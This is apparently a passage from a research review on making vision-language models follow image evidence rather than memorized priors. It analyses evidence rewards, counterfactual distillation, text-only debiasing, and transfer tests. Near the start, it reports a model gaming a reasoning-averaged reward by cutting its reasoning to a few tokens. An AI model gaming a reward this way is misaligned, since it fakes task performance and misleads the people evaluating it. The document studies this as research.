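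The choice of region limits what a model can learn from this reward about conflict images. The regions are boxes from COCO, a public dataset of photographs with labelled objects, and each box surrounds a whole object. For a question about a peacock's legs, the box would also cover its head and feathers. A model has to see the bird to recognize it and recall how many legs it has, so hiding the whole bird would lower the probability of the answer "two" whether the model recalled the number or counted the legs. The reward therefore encourages the model to look at the right object, but the region would have to cover only the legs to separate counting from recall.

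The training also showed that a model can game such a reward. One variant averaged the evidence score over all of the model's written reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. The model learned to drop words that did little to raise the average, and its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, as in "The beds/2", compared with 49.3 tokens when only the final answer was scored.

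### Results on nine benchmarks

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about attributes, counts and positions in COCO photographs. They compared it with several published models, including one trained with PAPO:

| Benchmark | Before training | PAPO | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 81.8% | 90.9% | 88.9% |
| SpatialEval | 59.2% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| HallusionBench | 68.6% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
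| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4% | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| FREAK | 12.2% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| MathVista | 63.1% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| MMBench | 84.7% | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 50.5% | 57.5% |
| ScienceQA | 84.0% | 85.6% | 87.1% |
| Average | 61.2% | 63.8% | 67.1% |

FREAK is the most relevant benchmark here because it tests fine details that can contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle, glasses with one arm and a rickshaw with three tyres. Accuracy more than doubled with the evidence reward but hardly changed with PAPO. PAPO did better on counting and spatial questions, where the pictures are less likely to contradict memory.

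These results do not isolate the effect of the reward, because the published models also differ in their training data. SophiaVL-R1, another model in the comparison, was trained on scores for its written reasoning, without comparing images. It reached 24.2% on FREAK, so most of the improvement there may not require a second version of the image.

A better-controlled experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B with each method on the same data for the same number of steps. The average score over the nine benchmarks was 62.5% before training, 61.2% after training with a correctness reward and 73.8% with the evidence reward. PAPO scored 41.1% because the model became stuck in repetitive reasoning.

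Much of the evidence reward's advantage over the correctness reward comes from the poor results of the model trained with the correctness reward. That model's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, fell from 66.2% to 36.0%, while the evidence reward raised accuracy to 75.7%. MMMU alone accounts for 4.4 points of the 12.6-point gap in the averages. On FREAK, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.7% with the correctness reward and to 23.1% with the evidence reward. Two-thirds of the gain on FREAK therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, and the comparison of regions added the remaining 4.4 points.

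The starting score of 10.0% is surprisingly low, given that the older Qwen3-VL-8B scored 28.9% before training. Qwen3-VL-8B gained much less from the evidence reward, with its FREAK accuracy rising to 31.2% and its average over the nine benchmarks rising by only 1.3 points. The large gains on Qwen3.5-9B may partly come from fixing another problem, such as reasoning that never reached an answer.

Training also made models less willing to answer without evidence. Some ScienceQA questions come with a blank picture, such as one about whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, but the trained model replied that it could not tell from the image, which counted as an error. On eight benchmarks without pictures, average accuracy fell by only 0.27 points, so the model seems to have kept most of its knowledge.

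### Rewarding "unknown" when the evidence is missing

*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) deliberately trains the model to refuse in this way, using three versions of each example. The model must mark the relevant region and answer the question when given the original image, answer "unknown" when that region is masked, and answer normally when irrelevant regions are masked instead. The third version keeps the model from learning to refuse whenever it detects a mask, and serves the same purpose as Gurram's control edits on medical images.

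When the relevant region is missing, the reward penalizes any specific answer, and the correct one most, because a correct answer without evidence suggests that the model guessed or remembered it. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer in 64.1% of cases with the evidence masked and 61.4% of cases with a completely different image. With GRIT, an earlier method, the rate was about 46% in both tests.

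Xu and colleagues also compared the full method with a version of GRPO that lacked both the reward for answering "unknown" and the reward for marking the right region. The full method was more accurate on five of six benchmarks, including a rise from 58.4% to 71.0% on spatial relations, but either reward could have caused the improvement. It is also easier to decline to answer when a peacock's legs are hidden than to count three legs when all of them are visible.

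### Distilling the change between two images

An edited picture with a different correct answer provides a more direct test, because the reward no longer depends on a judgement about which region matters. Sun and colleagues use pairs of original and edited pictures in Cross-World On-Policy Distillation, published in September 2026, the method that trains a student on how its teacher's predictions change between two images. They make the pairs in three steps:

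1. A planner, Qwen3.8-27B, receives a photograph, a multiple-choice question and the correct answer. It chooses a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and writes instructions for that edit.
2. An image editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, follows the instructions.
3. Another model compares the two pictures and rejects edits that failed or changed too much else.

This process produced 2,959 pairs from 5,079 candidates, 2,365 for training and 594 for a test called CWBench. The edits change colours, shapes, counts, positions and whether an object is present. Sun and colleagues say the third step checks whether the correct answer has changed, but the published prompt does not include the question. It covers only how faithfully the editor followed the instructions and preserved the rest of the scene. Some pairs may therefore have ambiguous answers.

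During training, the student writes an answer to the original image, $A$. At each position $t$ in that answer, both the student $S$ and the teacher $T$ predict the next token, once with image $A$ and once with the edited image $B$. One part of the loss makes the student match the teacher on each image separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{world}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{S,t}^A \,\|\, p_{T,t}^A\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{S,t}^B \,\|\, p_{T,t}^B\big)\right]$$

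where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the predicted distribution over next tokens. The other part matches how the predictions change. For the student, let $\Delta_{S,t} = \log p_{S,t}^A - \log p_{S,t}^B$, and define $\Delta_{T,t}$ in the same way for the teacher. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{trans}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\Delta_{S,t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\Delta_{T,t})\big)$$

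The softmax function turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one. In the main experiments, the full loss is the sum of the two parts.

Suppose "two" and "three" are the only possible answers. The teacher gives "two" a probability of 0.9 for the ordinary peacock and 0.3 for the three-legged one, so its odds of "two" against "three" are 21 times higher for the ordinary bird. If a student gives "two" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its odds are only 2.25 times higher. The student's predictions for the ordinary bird match the teacher's, but the transition loss is 0.37 because the student's odds change too little when the bird has an extra leg.

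Suppose the teacher has a prior that triples its odds of "two" for both pictures. Its probability of "two" becomes 0.96 for the ordinary bird and 0.56 for the altered one, so it gives the wrong answer for the altered bird. A student trained to match the teacher on each image would learn this error. But the odds of "two" are still 21 times higher for the ordinary bird, so the target of the transition loss has not changed.

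### What drops out of the gradient

The same cancellation holds for any number of possible answers. Let $z$ be the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and let $d = z^A - z^B$ be their difference between the two images. Adding the same error to the teacher's scores for both images leaves its difference $d_T$ unchanged. The gradient of the transition loss at one position, which determines how training changes the student's weights, is

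$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\mathrm{trans}} = (J_A - J_B)^{\top} F(r_S)\,(d_S - d_T)$$

Here $J_A$ and $J_B$ describe how the student's scores for each image respond to small changes in its weights $\theta$. The distribution $r_S$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(d_S)$, and $F(r_S)$ is a matrix calculated from it. If a change in the weights shifts the scores for both images equally, such as by making "two" less likely for every peacock, its effects cancel in $J_A - J_B$ and the transition loss does not encourage it. The transition loss therefore does not directly train a model to give unusual answers as a general habit.

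It does not correct such a habit either, because it depends only on the difference between the images. The other part of the loss has to set the right probabilities for each image, and it still copies the teacher's errors.

Shared errors are a practical concern in this method because the teacher is usually a slowly updated copy of the student. The teacher's one advantage over the student is a short hint about the answer, written by the original model. The teacher uses the same hint for both images, so a hint that gives the answer for the original image is wrong for the edited one.

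Sun and colleagues tested the cancellation by adding random errors to the teacher's scores. In the table, accuracy means answering correctly for both images in a pair:

| Training on both images | No added error | Same error for both images | Opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the transition loss | 59.1% | 47.0% | 56.0% |
| With the transition loss | 65.8% | 64.0% | 55.2% |

As the theory predicts, the transition loss protected the student from shared errors and made it more vulnerable to opposite ones. The paper describes the teacher in this test as a separate model with 9 billion parameters, but the scores without added errors match those for self-distillation. The full method scored only 55.4% elsewhere with a 9-billion-parameter teacher, so this description is probably wrong.

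### Were the comparisons fair?

The main results are for Qwen3.5-4B. "Both right" is the share of CWBench pairs where the model answered correctly for both images. The last column is the average over seven other benchmarks.

| Training | Images used in training | Both right | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.6% | 77.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Not stated | 48.6% | 77.4% |
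| GRPO | Not stated | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| Distillation from a larger model | Original only | 49.5% | 78.1% |
| Self-distillation | Original only | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Distillation on both images, no transition loss | Both | 59.1% | 79.4% |
| Full method | Both | 65.8% | 81.0% |

All methods used the training split of CWBench, but standard distillation and self-distillation used only the original image from each pair. The paper does not specify whether supervised fine-tuning and GRPO used one image or both. If they used only the originals, their small gains are not evidence of how well ordinary training on edited pairs would work.

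The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the student trains on both images and only the transition loss differs. Adding that loss raised the score by 6.7 points. Including the edited images did not help by itself, since self-distillation with only the originals scored slightly higher than with both. With a larger model as the teacher, the full method scored 5.9 points higher than standard distillation, but it also used the edited images, which standard distillation did not.

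Most of the gain in getting both answers right can be explained by better accuracy on single images, so it is limited evidence that the model follows changes in the image. Before training, the model was right for 62.0% of the original images and 79.5% of the edited ones. If success on one image were unrelated to success on the other, it would get both right 49.2% of the time, close to the actual 47.6%. After the full training, the same calculation gives 64.7%, and the actual figure is 65.8%.

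Accuracy rose to 78.1% on the original images and 82.8% on the edited ones, with most of the improvement on the originals. In benchmarks of conflict images, models usually do much better on the originals, so the higher accuracy on edited images here suggests that few of these edits contradict a strong prior. The planner also has to reject edits that would be too small to see clearly, which may make the edited details easier to recognize than the original ones.

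The test pairs come from the same source datasets, planner, editor and checking process as the training pairs, and cover the same kinds of edit. A trained model could therefore do better because it is familiar with the questions or the editor's style. This also makes it harder to compare trained models with much larger ones that had not trained on such pairs, such as Kimi-K3, which got both answers right 50.0% of the time.

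Sun and colleagues checked whether the student had simply learned to react to every edit. They replaced the question with one about an unedited part of the scene, for which the edit should not matter. The score on this test was 59.9% before training, 66.5% after self-distillation, and 73.6% after the full training.

The seven outside benchmarks are better evidence that the training has wider benefits, because their images do not come from this pipeline. They cover small details, everyday scenes, hallucinations and outside knowledge, though none consists mainly of conflict images. The full method raised their average score by 3.7 points, compared with 18.2 points on CWBench. It beat self-distillation by 1.2 points on the outside benchmarks and 5.2 points on CWBench.

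The transition loss's share of the outside gain is less certain. The full method averages 81.0% in both the main comparison and a separate experiment that varied the weight of this loss. Without the loss, the average is 79.4% in the main comparison and 77.7% in the separate experiment, so the loss contributed either 1.5 or 3.2 points.

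## Training on text that contradicts common knowledge

When a model improves after training on edited images, it may only have learned to recognize the editing. Training on text alone rules this out, because the model sees no images during training. If it then does better on conflict images, the training must have changed either how the language decoder chooses an answer or what the model knows. Two studies from 2026 tried this, one with written scenes that contradict common knowledge and the other with sentences about rare but real exceptions.

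### Whether lessons from text carry over to images

Studies of reasoning suggest that training on text can improve reasoning about images. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), a model fine-tuned only on general text outperformed earlier image-trained models on several general and medical benchmarks. In *VOLD* (2025), a vision-language model learned from a text-only teacher model and improved on visual reasoning tests without further training on images. Han and colleagues trace some of this ability to pre-training. Models pre-trained on more reasoning text, such as code, gave more detailed and coherent explanations when solving visual problems.

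But training on text doesn't always transfer to images. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) compares performance on the same tasks presented as text and as images. After supervised training on the text version, accuracy in the worst case was more than 94 points lower on images than on text. Reinforcement learning on text gave better results on images than supervised training.

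In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) copied the weight changes that reinforcement learning had made in language models into the language part of vision-language models. In 12 of 15 comparisons, keeping only the dominant directions of the change worked better than blending in the whole change. Some of what a model learns from text therefore seems to be of little use for images.

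*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which is closer to the problem of priors, trained only the language layers of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. Part of the gain carried over to questions from new sources. This suggests that changing the decoder can reduce reliance on priors, but the training used images, so it doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

The reasoning studies also make gains from text training harder to interpret. If practice at reasoning in text can improve answers about pictures in general, a model may do better on conflict images for that reason rather than because the text contradicted common knowledge.

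### Correct answers among repeated samples

Ling, Li and colleagues introduced Text-Anchored Cross-Modal Transfer (TACT) in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (August 2026). They argue that models already perceive the unusual detail in an image, but that the decoder then favours the usual answer. To test this, they sampled eight answers from each of three open models for every question about an altered image.

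The questions came from *CDH-Bench*, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) built from 300 pairs of altered and ordinary images. The pairs are divided equally among counts, relations and attributes. Each four-option question includes both the correct answer and the one that common sense suggests.

Ling and colleagues used two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The second is the chance that all $k$ are the prior answer:

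$$\text{prior-lock@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{p}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n = 8$ is the number of samples, $p$ is the number that give the prior answer, and the average is over questions. In one example, a chair floats in mid-air, but seven of the eight answers put it on the floor and only one correctly describes it as floating. For this question, prior-lock falls from 7/8 for one sample to 3/4 for two and zero for eight, while pass@k rises from 1/8 for one sample to 1 for eight.

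Across the three models, going from one sample to eight raised pass@k by 15 to 22 points and lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points. These results are weak evidence for Ling and colleagues' conclusion that perception is not the bottleneck. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right 25% of the time with one sample and at least once in eight samples 90% of the time. The correct answer about the chair is a little more convincing because the model also wrote that the legs did not touch the rug. Repeating the study with blank images would show how many correct answers appear by luck.

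A second test has the same problem. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 132 of 285 questions incorrectly and gave the prior answer in 109 of those cases. Ling and colleagues then asked the 132 questions again, telling the model to first describe exactly what it saw and then answer. This corrected 35 of them, or 26.5%, but random guessing would have corrected about 33. They also did not repeat the questions the model had answered correctly, so the new prompt might have caused errors on those.

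The blocking experiments of Wang and colleagues are better evidence that models fail to use what they see, at least for colours and small counts. TACT only requires models to perceive enough of the altered details for a different decision to help.

### From common facts to contradictory scenes

To create the training text, annotators first listed 28 categories of common knowledge that a scene could violate. Ling and colleagues then collected facts in the form of an entity, an attribute and its usual value, such as strawberry, colour, red. Nearly two-thirds of the training items started from text labels in Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs. Most of the others came from knowledge bases, and a language model wrote the remaining 7.8%. The next steps turned each fact into a question:

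1. Qwen3-VL-8B answered three differently worded questions about the fact, ten times each and without an image. If at least 24 of the 30 answers gave the usual value, the fact counted as a strong prior.
2. A language model suggested six other values. Software removed any that Qwen3-VL-8B had already given more than six times in the first step.
3. The language model wrote a plain caption for each remaining value. In a separate session, it judged whether the caption contradicted the fact and whether a photograph could show the scene. A blue strawberry passed, but a white one did not, because white strawberries exist.
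4. The model expanded the chosen caption into a scene of 60 to 100 words, without mentioning the usual value or using words like "unusual".
5. The scene took the place of the image in the prompt, followed by a multiple-choice, two-option or true-or-false question.

For relations, the method simply swapped the roles, so "the boat is in the water" became "the water is in the boat".

The method left weaker priors unchanged, on the grounds that a value the model rarely gives is already a rare fact. This is questionable because the collected values are the usual ones, so a low score could just mean that the model does not know the fact well. A later step probably removed many of these cases by dropping questions that the model already answered correctly.

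### Sorting the model's own reasoning

Ling and colleagues next had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through each question. If its first answer was wrong, they sampled several more. When at least one was correct, they paired it with a response that gave the prior answer to make a DPO example, and also added the correct response to the supervised training set. When none was correct, a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, had up to three attempts to supply a correct response for supervised training.

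One of the published pairs is about a blue American football made of worn leather. In the preferred response, the model takes "blue surface" as evidence that the ball is not brown. In the rejected one, it suggests that the ball may be resting on something blue and concludes that the ball is brown because leather usually is. DPO makes both the wrong answer and the reasoning that dismisses the evidence less likely.

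This produced 4,864 responses for supervised training and 2,966 pairs for DPO. If every pair also contributed one response to supervised training, as the published procedure specifies, the larger model wrote the remaining 1,898 responses (39%). Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason like a model about 50 times larger.

Training used LoRA to update only the language decoder, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced most of the gain. On CAIT, the benchmark of reversed roles, it raised accuracy from 70.5% to 84.2%, and adding DPO raised it to 87.5%. DPO alone reached only about 72.5%, but it used fewer examples and a learning rate 20 times lower, so this result doesn't show that preference training is less suited to the problem.

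### Results on three image benchmarks

The table gives accuracy on conflict images. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the two versions of CDH-Bench count as one.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | After TACT | Qwen3-VL-32B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDH-Bench, four options | 54.7% | 67.3% | 57.3% |
| CDH-Bench, yes or no | 53.7% | 68.0% | 49.7% |
| CAIT | 70.5% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| VLind-Bench | 75.7% | 86.1% | 81.4% |
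| Average | 66.8% | 80.4% | 71.3% |

These are large gains for a model that saw no images during this training, and they put it ahead of an untrained model four times its size. The average share of prior answers fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. Most of these questions have two possible answers, so that share has to fall when accuracy rises. The four-option questions are more informative: prior answers fell from 37.0% to 24.7%, while other wrong answers stayed at about 8%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from cases where the model would otherwise have given the usual answer.

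The comparison with rival methods is much less informative. Ling and colleagues tested five rivals, whose average scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.1%. They describe the models behind these scores only as having 7 billion parameters. The scores are close to the 50.9% of untrained LLaVA-1.6, so the rivals probably ran on older LLaVA models. TACT started from a model that already scored 66.8%. None of the rivals was applied to that model, so the results do not show which method works best.

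Scores on these benchmarks also depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured 42.0% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B on the four-option questions and 45.0% on the yes-or-no questions. The first figure is 12.7 points below the starting score in the TACT study, a difference as large as the gain from training. In the original CAIT study, where a structured prompt nearly doubled the same model's accuracy, Ling and colleagues measured 64.3% when the model reasoned briefly.

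The TACT training questions also ask for brief reasoning, so part of the gain may come from the model getting better at using that format. Testing the trained model with direct answers and with the structured prompt would show how much of the gain remains.

### What the model may have learned from the scenes

The unusual answer is correct in every training question, as it is in CAIT, so the model could have learned to choose the less plausible option without reading the scene. This habit cannot fully explain the results, because accuracy on the ordinary images in CDH-Bench and VLind-Bench changed by no more than 0.3 points.

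The model could also produce all of these results by choosing the unusual option whenever anything in the scene seems strange. To test this, researchers could show the floating chair and ask how many legs it has, with four and five among the options. A model that follows the image should answer four, whereas one that favors unusual options in strange scenes might choose five.

The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary text. Ling and colleagues could have used the same steps to write scenes that agree with common knowledge, then trained a second model on the same amount of reasoning. If that model improved nearly as much as the first on conflict images, the contradictions would matter less than practice at reasoning. A further comparison without the larger model's responses would show how much they contributed.

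Written scenes also cannot teach a model to count. One scene describes a butterfly knife whose "three blades" meet at a screw. To answer how many blades the knife has, the model only has to copy the number from the text instead of giving the usual one. With a picture of a three-legged peacock, the model would first have to find and count the legs, so text training can help only if the model already detects the third leg.

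### Overlap between the training text and the tests

All 28 categories in the training data match kinds of alteration in the three test benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Matching training categories | Training items |
|---|---|---|
| VLind-Bench | 11, including colour, habitat, history and weight | 2,866 |
| CAIT | 6, including prey hunting predators and children caring for parents | 2,413 |
| CDH-Bench | The other 11, including number of parts, position, material and temperature | 2,551 |

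The 11 categories in the first row have the same names as the concepts Lee and colleagues used to build VLind-Bench. The six in the second row correspond to the six types of scene in CAIT, which three of the same researchers had helped create. Some categories, such as colour, appear in more than one benchmark.

Ling and colleagues removed from the training data entities that appear in the benchmarks. Of the four distances between training and test, this is the one with new objects but the same kinds of alteration. The separation may be looser for family roles, because the number of relatives to swap is limited.

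The training questions also resemble the benchmark questions in format. The true-or-false questions in training and in VLind-Bench both include the instruction to "forget real-world common sense". The two-option training questions, like those in CAIT, ask which option better describes the image. The multiple-choice questions, like those in CDH-Bench, have four options that include the usual answer. Ling and colleagues did replace the letters in CAIT with numbers, in case the model had learned to prefer a particular letter.

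The study is therefore good evidence of transfer from text to images, but it does not test transfer to categories absent from training. It could have done so by leaving out one category at a time, for example by training on everything except colour and then asking about blue strawberries.

The overall scores also show little about individual kinds of alteration. Only 93 of the 7,830 training items, about 1%, concern the number of parts. Counting makes up a third of CDH-Bench, but Ling and colleagues do not report its post-training results separately. The average gain could come mostly from relations and attributes, with little change in how the model answers questions about legs.

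### Sentences about rare exceptions

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues introduced Model-Aware Prior Softening (MAPS), which trains a model on sentences rather than scenes and questions. For each common belief, Claude Opus 4.7 writes a question with ten possible answers. The model to be trained answers without an image, and MAPS selects the belief if the model gives any one answer a probability above 90%. Claude then writes 20 sentences describing real exceptions to each selected belief. The model trains on these sentences with LoRA for two epochs.

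For the belief that swans are white, a suitable sentence might describe the black swans of Australia. Training on this sentence only makes the model more likely to produce text about the exception, whereas a TACT scene makes it choose between the text it is given and the facts it has memorized. MAPS therefore tests whether changing a model's knowledge is enough to change how it answers questions about pictures.

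On ViSiP-Bench, the prior adherence rate of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 42.7% to 35.1%. Its accuracy on the same kind of conflict rose from 51.3% to 59.0%, and other wrong answers stayed at about 6%. Ma and colleagues also applied MAPS to six other models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, without adjusting the settings for each one. Adherence fell by 3.4 to 8.1 points in all six.

Unlike the TACT study, this one compared methods on the same base model:

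| Method on Qwen3-VL-8B | Prior adherence rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 42.7% |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.6% |
| PAI, which boosts attention to the image and subtracts text-only predictions | 39.0% |
| NaPO | 37.1% |
| MAPS | 35.1% |
| Post-hoc, which penalizes answers that are likely without the image | 32.1% |

PAI achieved almost half the reduction without any training. Post-hoc reduced adherence more than MAPS did, but it greatly lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, while MAPS changed them little.

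### Did MAPS soften the priors?

Weakening a model's prior could change its answers even if its perception stays the same. In the odds formula of Yang and colleagues, the prior would weaken while the evidence from the image stayed equally strong.

The published results do not clearly support this explanation. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 147 of the 4,500 questions correctly before training and 154 after, so the exceptions had not become its default answers. Its average visual information gain, which is how much seeing the image raises the log-odds of the correct answer, rose from 10.6 to 18.8.

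This second number limits how soft the priors can be. These log-odds cannot exceed 16.1, and they are negative whenever the model chooses a wrong answer, which it did on about 40% of the questions. Their average with the image must therefore be below 9.8. Since the average gain is 18.8, the average without the image must be below −9, or odds of about 1 to 8,000.

Even after training, the model therefore assigned extremely low probabilities to the exceptions without the image. Its priors may have been even stronger before training, but the published averages are not enough to tell. Ma and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the probabilities with and without the image separately. The information gain may have grown partly because the model's probabilities became more extreme in general.

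### Whether the sentences covered the tested beliefs

The training sentences are probably about the same beliefs as the test. MAPS starts from a list of beliefs, and the only list Ma and colleagues describe is the 1,200 they used to build ViSiP-Bench. They kept the training text separate from the benchmark "at the prompt level", which would prevent them from reusing prompts but not beliefs.

The same exceptions may appear in both the benchmark and the training text, because Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the exceptions for the benchmark and also wrote the training sentences. Many beliefs have only a few well-known exceptions, and a black swan is an obvious choice for both sets. The model would still need the picture to know when the exception applies, and its low accuracy without images is evidence that it did not simply memorize the test answers. But it could have learned that particular exceptions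 exist without learning to follow images in general.

An experiment with the selection threshold suggests that covering the right beliefs matters. Ma and colleagues varied the probability a belief needed to be selected, while keeping the total amount of training text the same:

| Minimum probability | Prior adherence rate | Reduction from 42.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38.4% | 4.3 points |
| 90% | 35.1% | 7.6 points |
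| 80% | 34.2% | 8.4 points |
| 50% | 33.1% | 9.6 points |

A lower threshold selects more beliefs, with fewer sentences about each. The reduction more than doubled from the highest threshold to the lowest, as expected if the sentences mainly affect the beliefs they mention. The result could also reflect a more general change, because more varied text might teach the model a broader lesson. Ma and colleagues chose 90% because lower thresholds reduced scores on general benchmarks. They also describe the 50% threshold as worse on ViSiP-Bench, but their numbers contradict this.

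To distinguish between the two explanations, Ma and colleagues could train a model on exceptions to 600 of the beliefs and test it on both those and the other 600. If adherence fell by a similar amount on both halves, the sentences would have changed how the model uses images more generally. If it fell only on the first half, MAPS would need new sentences for every belief that might mislead a model.

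## Tests on kinds of alteration left out of training

A model that has learned to follow images in general should do better on kinds of alteration that never appeared in its training. The most direct test is to train it on some kinds, such as extra legs and changed colours, and test it on another, such as reversed roles. Few studies have done this. For example, the training for the text-trained methods TACT and MAPS probably covered the same categories or beliefs as their tests.

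### Every training kind against every test kind

In the full version of this test, researchers train a separate copy of a model on each kind of alteration, using the same number of examples for each, and then test every copy on every kind. The numbers below are invented to show how a model trained only on altered counts might score, depending on what it had learned.

| What the model learned (invented accuracies) | Altered counts | Altered colours | Reversed roles | Ordinary pictures | Normal details in altered pictures |
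|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (before training) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| To follow images in general | 70% | 80% | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| To handle altered counts only | 70% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| To always give the unusual answer | 70% | 80% | 75% | 35% | 30% |
| To give the unusual answer when a picture looks strange | 70% | 80% | 75% | 90% | 30% |

The first column does not distinguish between the four kinds of learning. The next two columns identify a model that has learned only about counts, but they do not distinguish a habit of giving unusual answers from general learning. Testing the model on ordinary pictures reveals the habit if the model applies it everywhere. If the model applies it only to strange pictures, the test also needs questions about normal details in those pictures, such as the colour of a three-legged peacock with the usual blue feathers.

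Some kinds of alteration are easier than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare across columns. A fairer measure is the share of the possible gain that carries over. Let $a_{jk}$ be the accuracy on kind $k$ after training on kind $j$, and $a_{0k}$ the accuracy on kind $k$ before training. Then

$$T_{jk} = \frac{a_{jk} - a_{0k}}{a_{kk} - a_{0k}}$$

is 1 if training on kind $j$ helps as much as training on kind $k$ itself, 0 if it does not help, and negative if it does harm. Suppose that training on colours would raise colour accuracy from 50% to 90% in the invented example. The general learner's 80% then gives a transfer of 0.75, and the count specialist's 50% gives 0.

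Joshi and He published tables like this for edited text. One covers yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each of its training sets had 9,427 examples, and in the last three rows, 683 of those were edits of a single type.

| Edits in training | Test: single words replaced | Test: negation changed | Test: phrases replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Single words replaced | 77.4% | 64.3% | 80.8% |
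| Negation changed | 63.2% | 72.9% | 66.7% |
| Phrases replaced | 72.3% | 64.9% | 75.6% |

Transfer depends heavily on which type of edit is used for training and which for testing. Training on replaced phrases gave 56% of the possible gain on replaced words, and training on replaced words helped with phrases even more than training on phrases did. But training on negation slightly lowered accuracy on both words and phrases, and neither of those types helped much with negation. A study that left out only one type could therefore have found excellent transfer or almost none, depending on whether that type was phrases or negation.

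### What the existing conflict images would allow

A limited search found no experiment with VLMBias, CAIT or a similar set of conflict images that leaves one kind of alteration out of training at a time. Data for such an experiment are available, though no single dataset is ideal.

Most questions in VLMBias are about counts, so training on logos and flags and then testing on animals would mainly test new objects, not a new kind of alteration. Vo and colleagues also used only 66 unmodified images to check that models knew the familiar subjects, so one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. A study of training would need more unmodified images.

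A harder test would combine datasets. Researchers could train a model on the recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact and test it on the altered animals in VLMBias, then do the reverse. The two sets also differ in style, since one shows single objects on white backgrounds and the other shows full scenes, so if transfer failed, the new style might be the cause. Adding ordinary pictures in both styles would help researchers check this.

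CAIT could support a narrower experiment. Ling and colleagues sorted its 400 scenes of reversed roles into six types, including prey hunting predators (18%), children caring for their elders (14%) and objects acting on their own (9.5%). A model could be tested on prey hunting predators after training on the other five types. The test would have 72 pictures and a margin of error of almost 12 percentage points, and the reversed sentence would still be correct every time. Ling and colleagues reported only overall accuracy for their own fine-tuned models.

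### Misleading cues of unseen types

The closest large experiment studies a related problem, in which a picture contains no impossible object but includes a cue that suggests the wrong answer. For example, a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such cues and tested whether training on some of them helps with others.

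To build the SpuriVerse benchmark, Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly in four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers kept 194. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. SpuriVerse has one original photograph and ten generated pictures for each of the 124 remaining cues.

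They then split the cues, not just the pictures, into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen cues, photographs | Unseen cues, generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| One photograph per cue | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
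| Ten generated pictures per cue | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

Training on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on photographs with unseen cues. Llama-3.2-11B had a similar gain, from 41.6% to 80.0%. The set of ordinary questions was about as large as the set of generated pictures, so Qwen's gain did not come just from more training. Training on ordinary questions did raise Llama's accuracy by 7.2 points, so more training may explain a small part of its improvement. The test had only about 25 photographs, but the main gains are too large to be due to chance.

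The 14-point drop on ordinary questions may mean that the model learned to reject whatever answer first seems obvious, because the tempting answer is wrong in every training example with a cue. Random guessing scores 40.7% on SpuriVerse, which implies that many questions have only two options. If all questions have two to four options, a model that always spotted the tempting answer, ruled it out and guessed among the rest would score about 72% to 75%, close to the trained model's results.

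However, the model must have learned to tell ordinary questions from those about photographs with unseen cues. Rejecting the obvious answer on a random 17% of questions would explain why accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to about 67%, but accuracy on the photographs with unseen cues would reach only about 42%, far below the actual 78.4%. The model may examine the whole scene more carefully, or it may recognize a typical misleading cue and reject the answer it suggests. Testing it on pictures in which the cue is accurate, such as an umbrella in real rain, would help distinguish these explanations.

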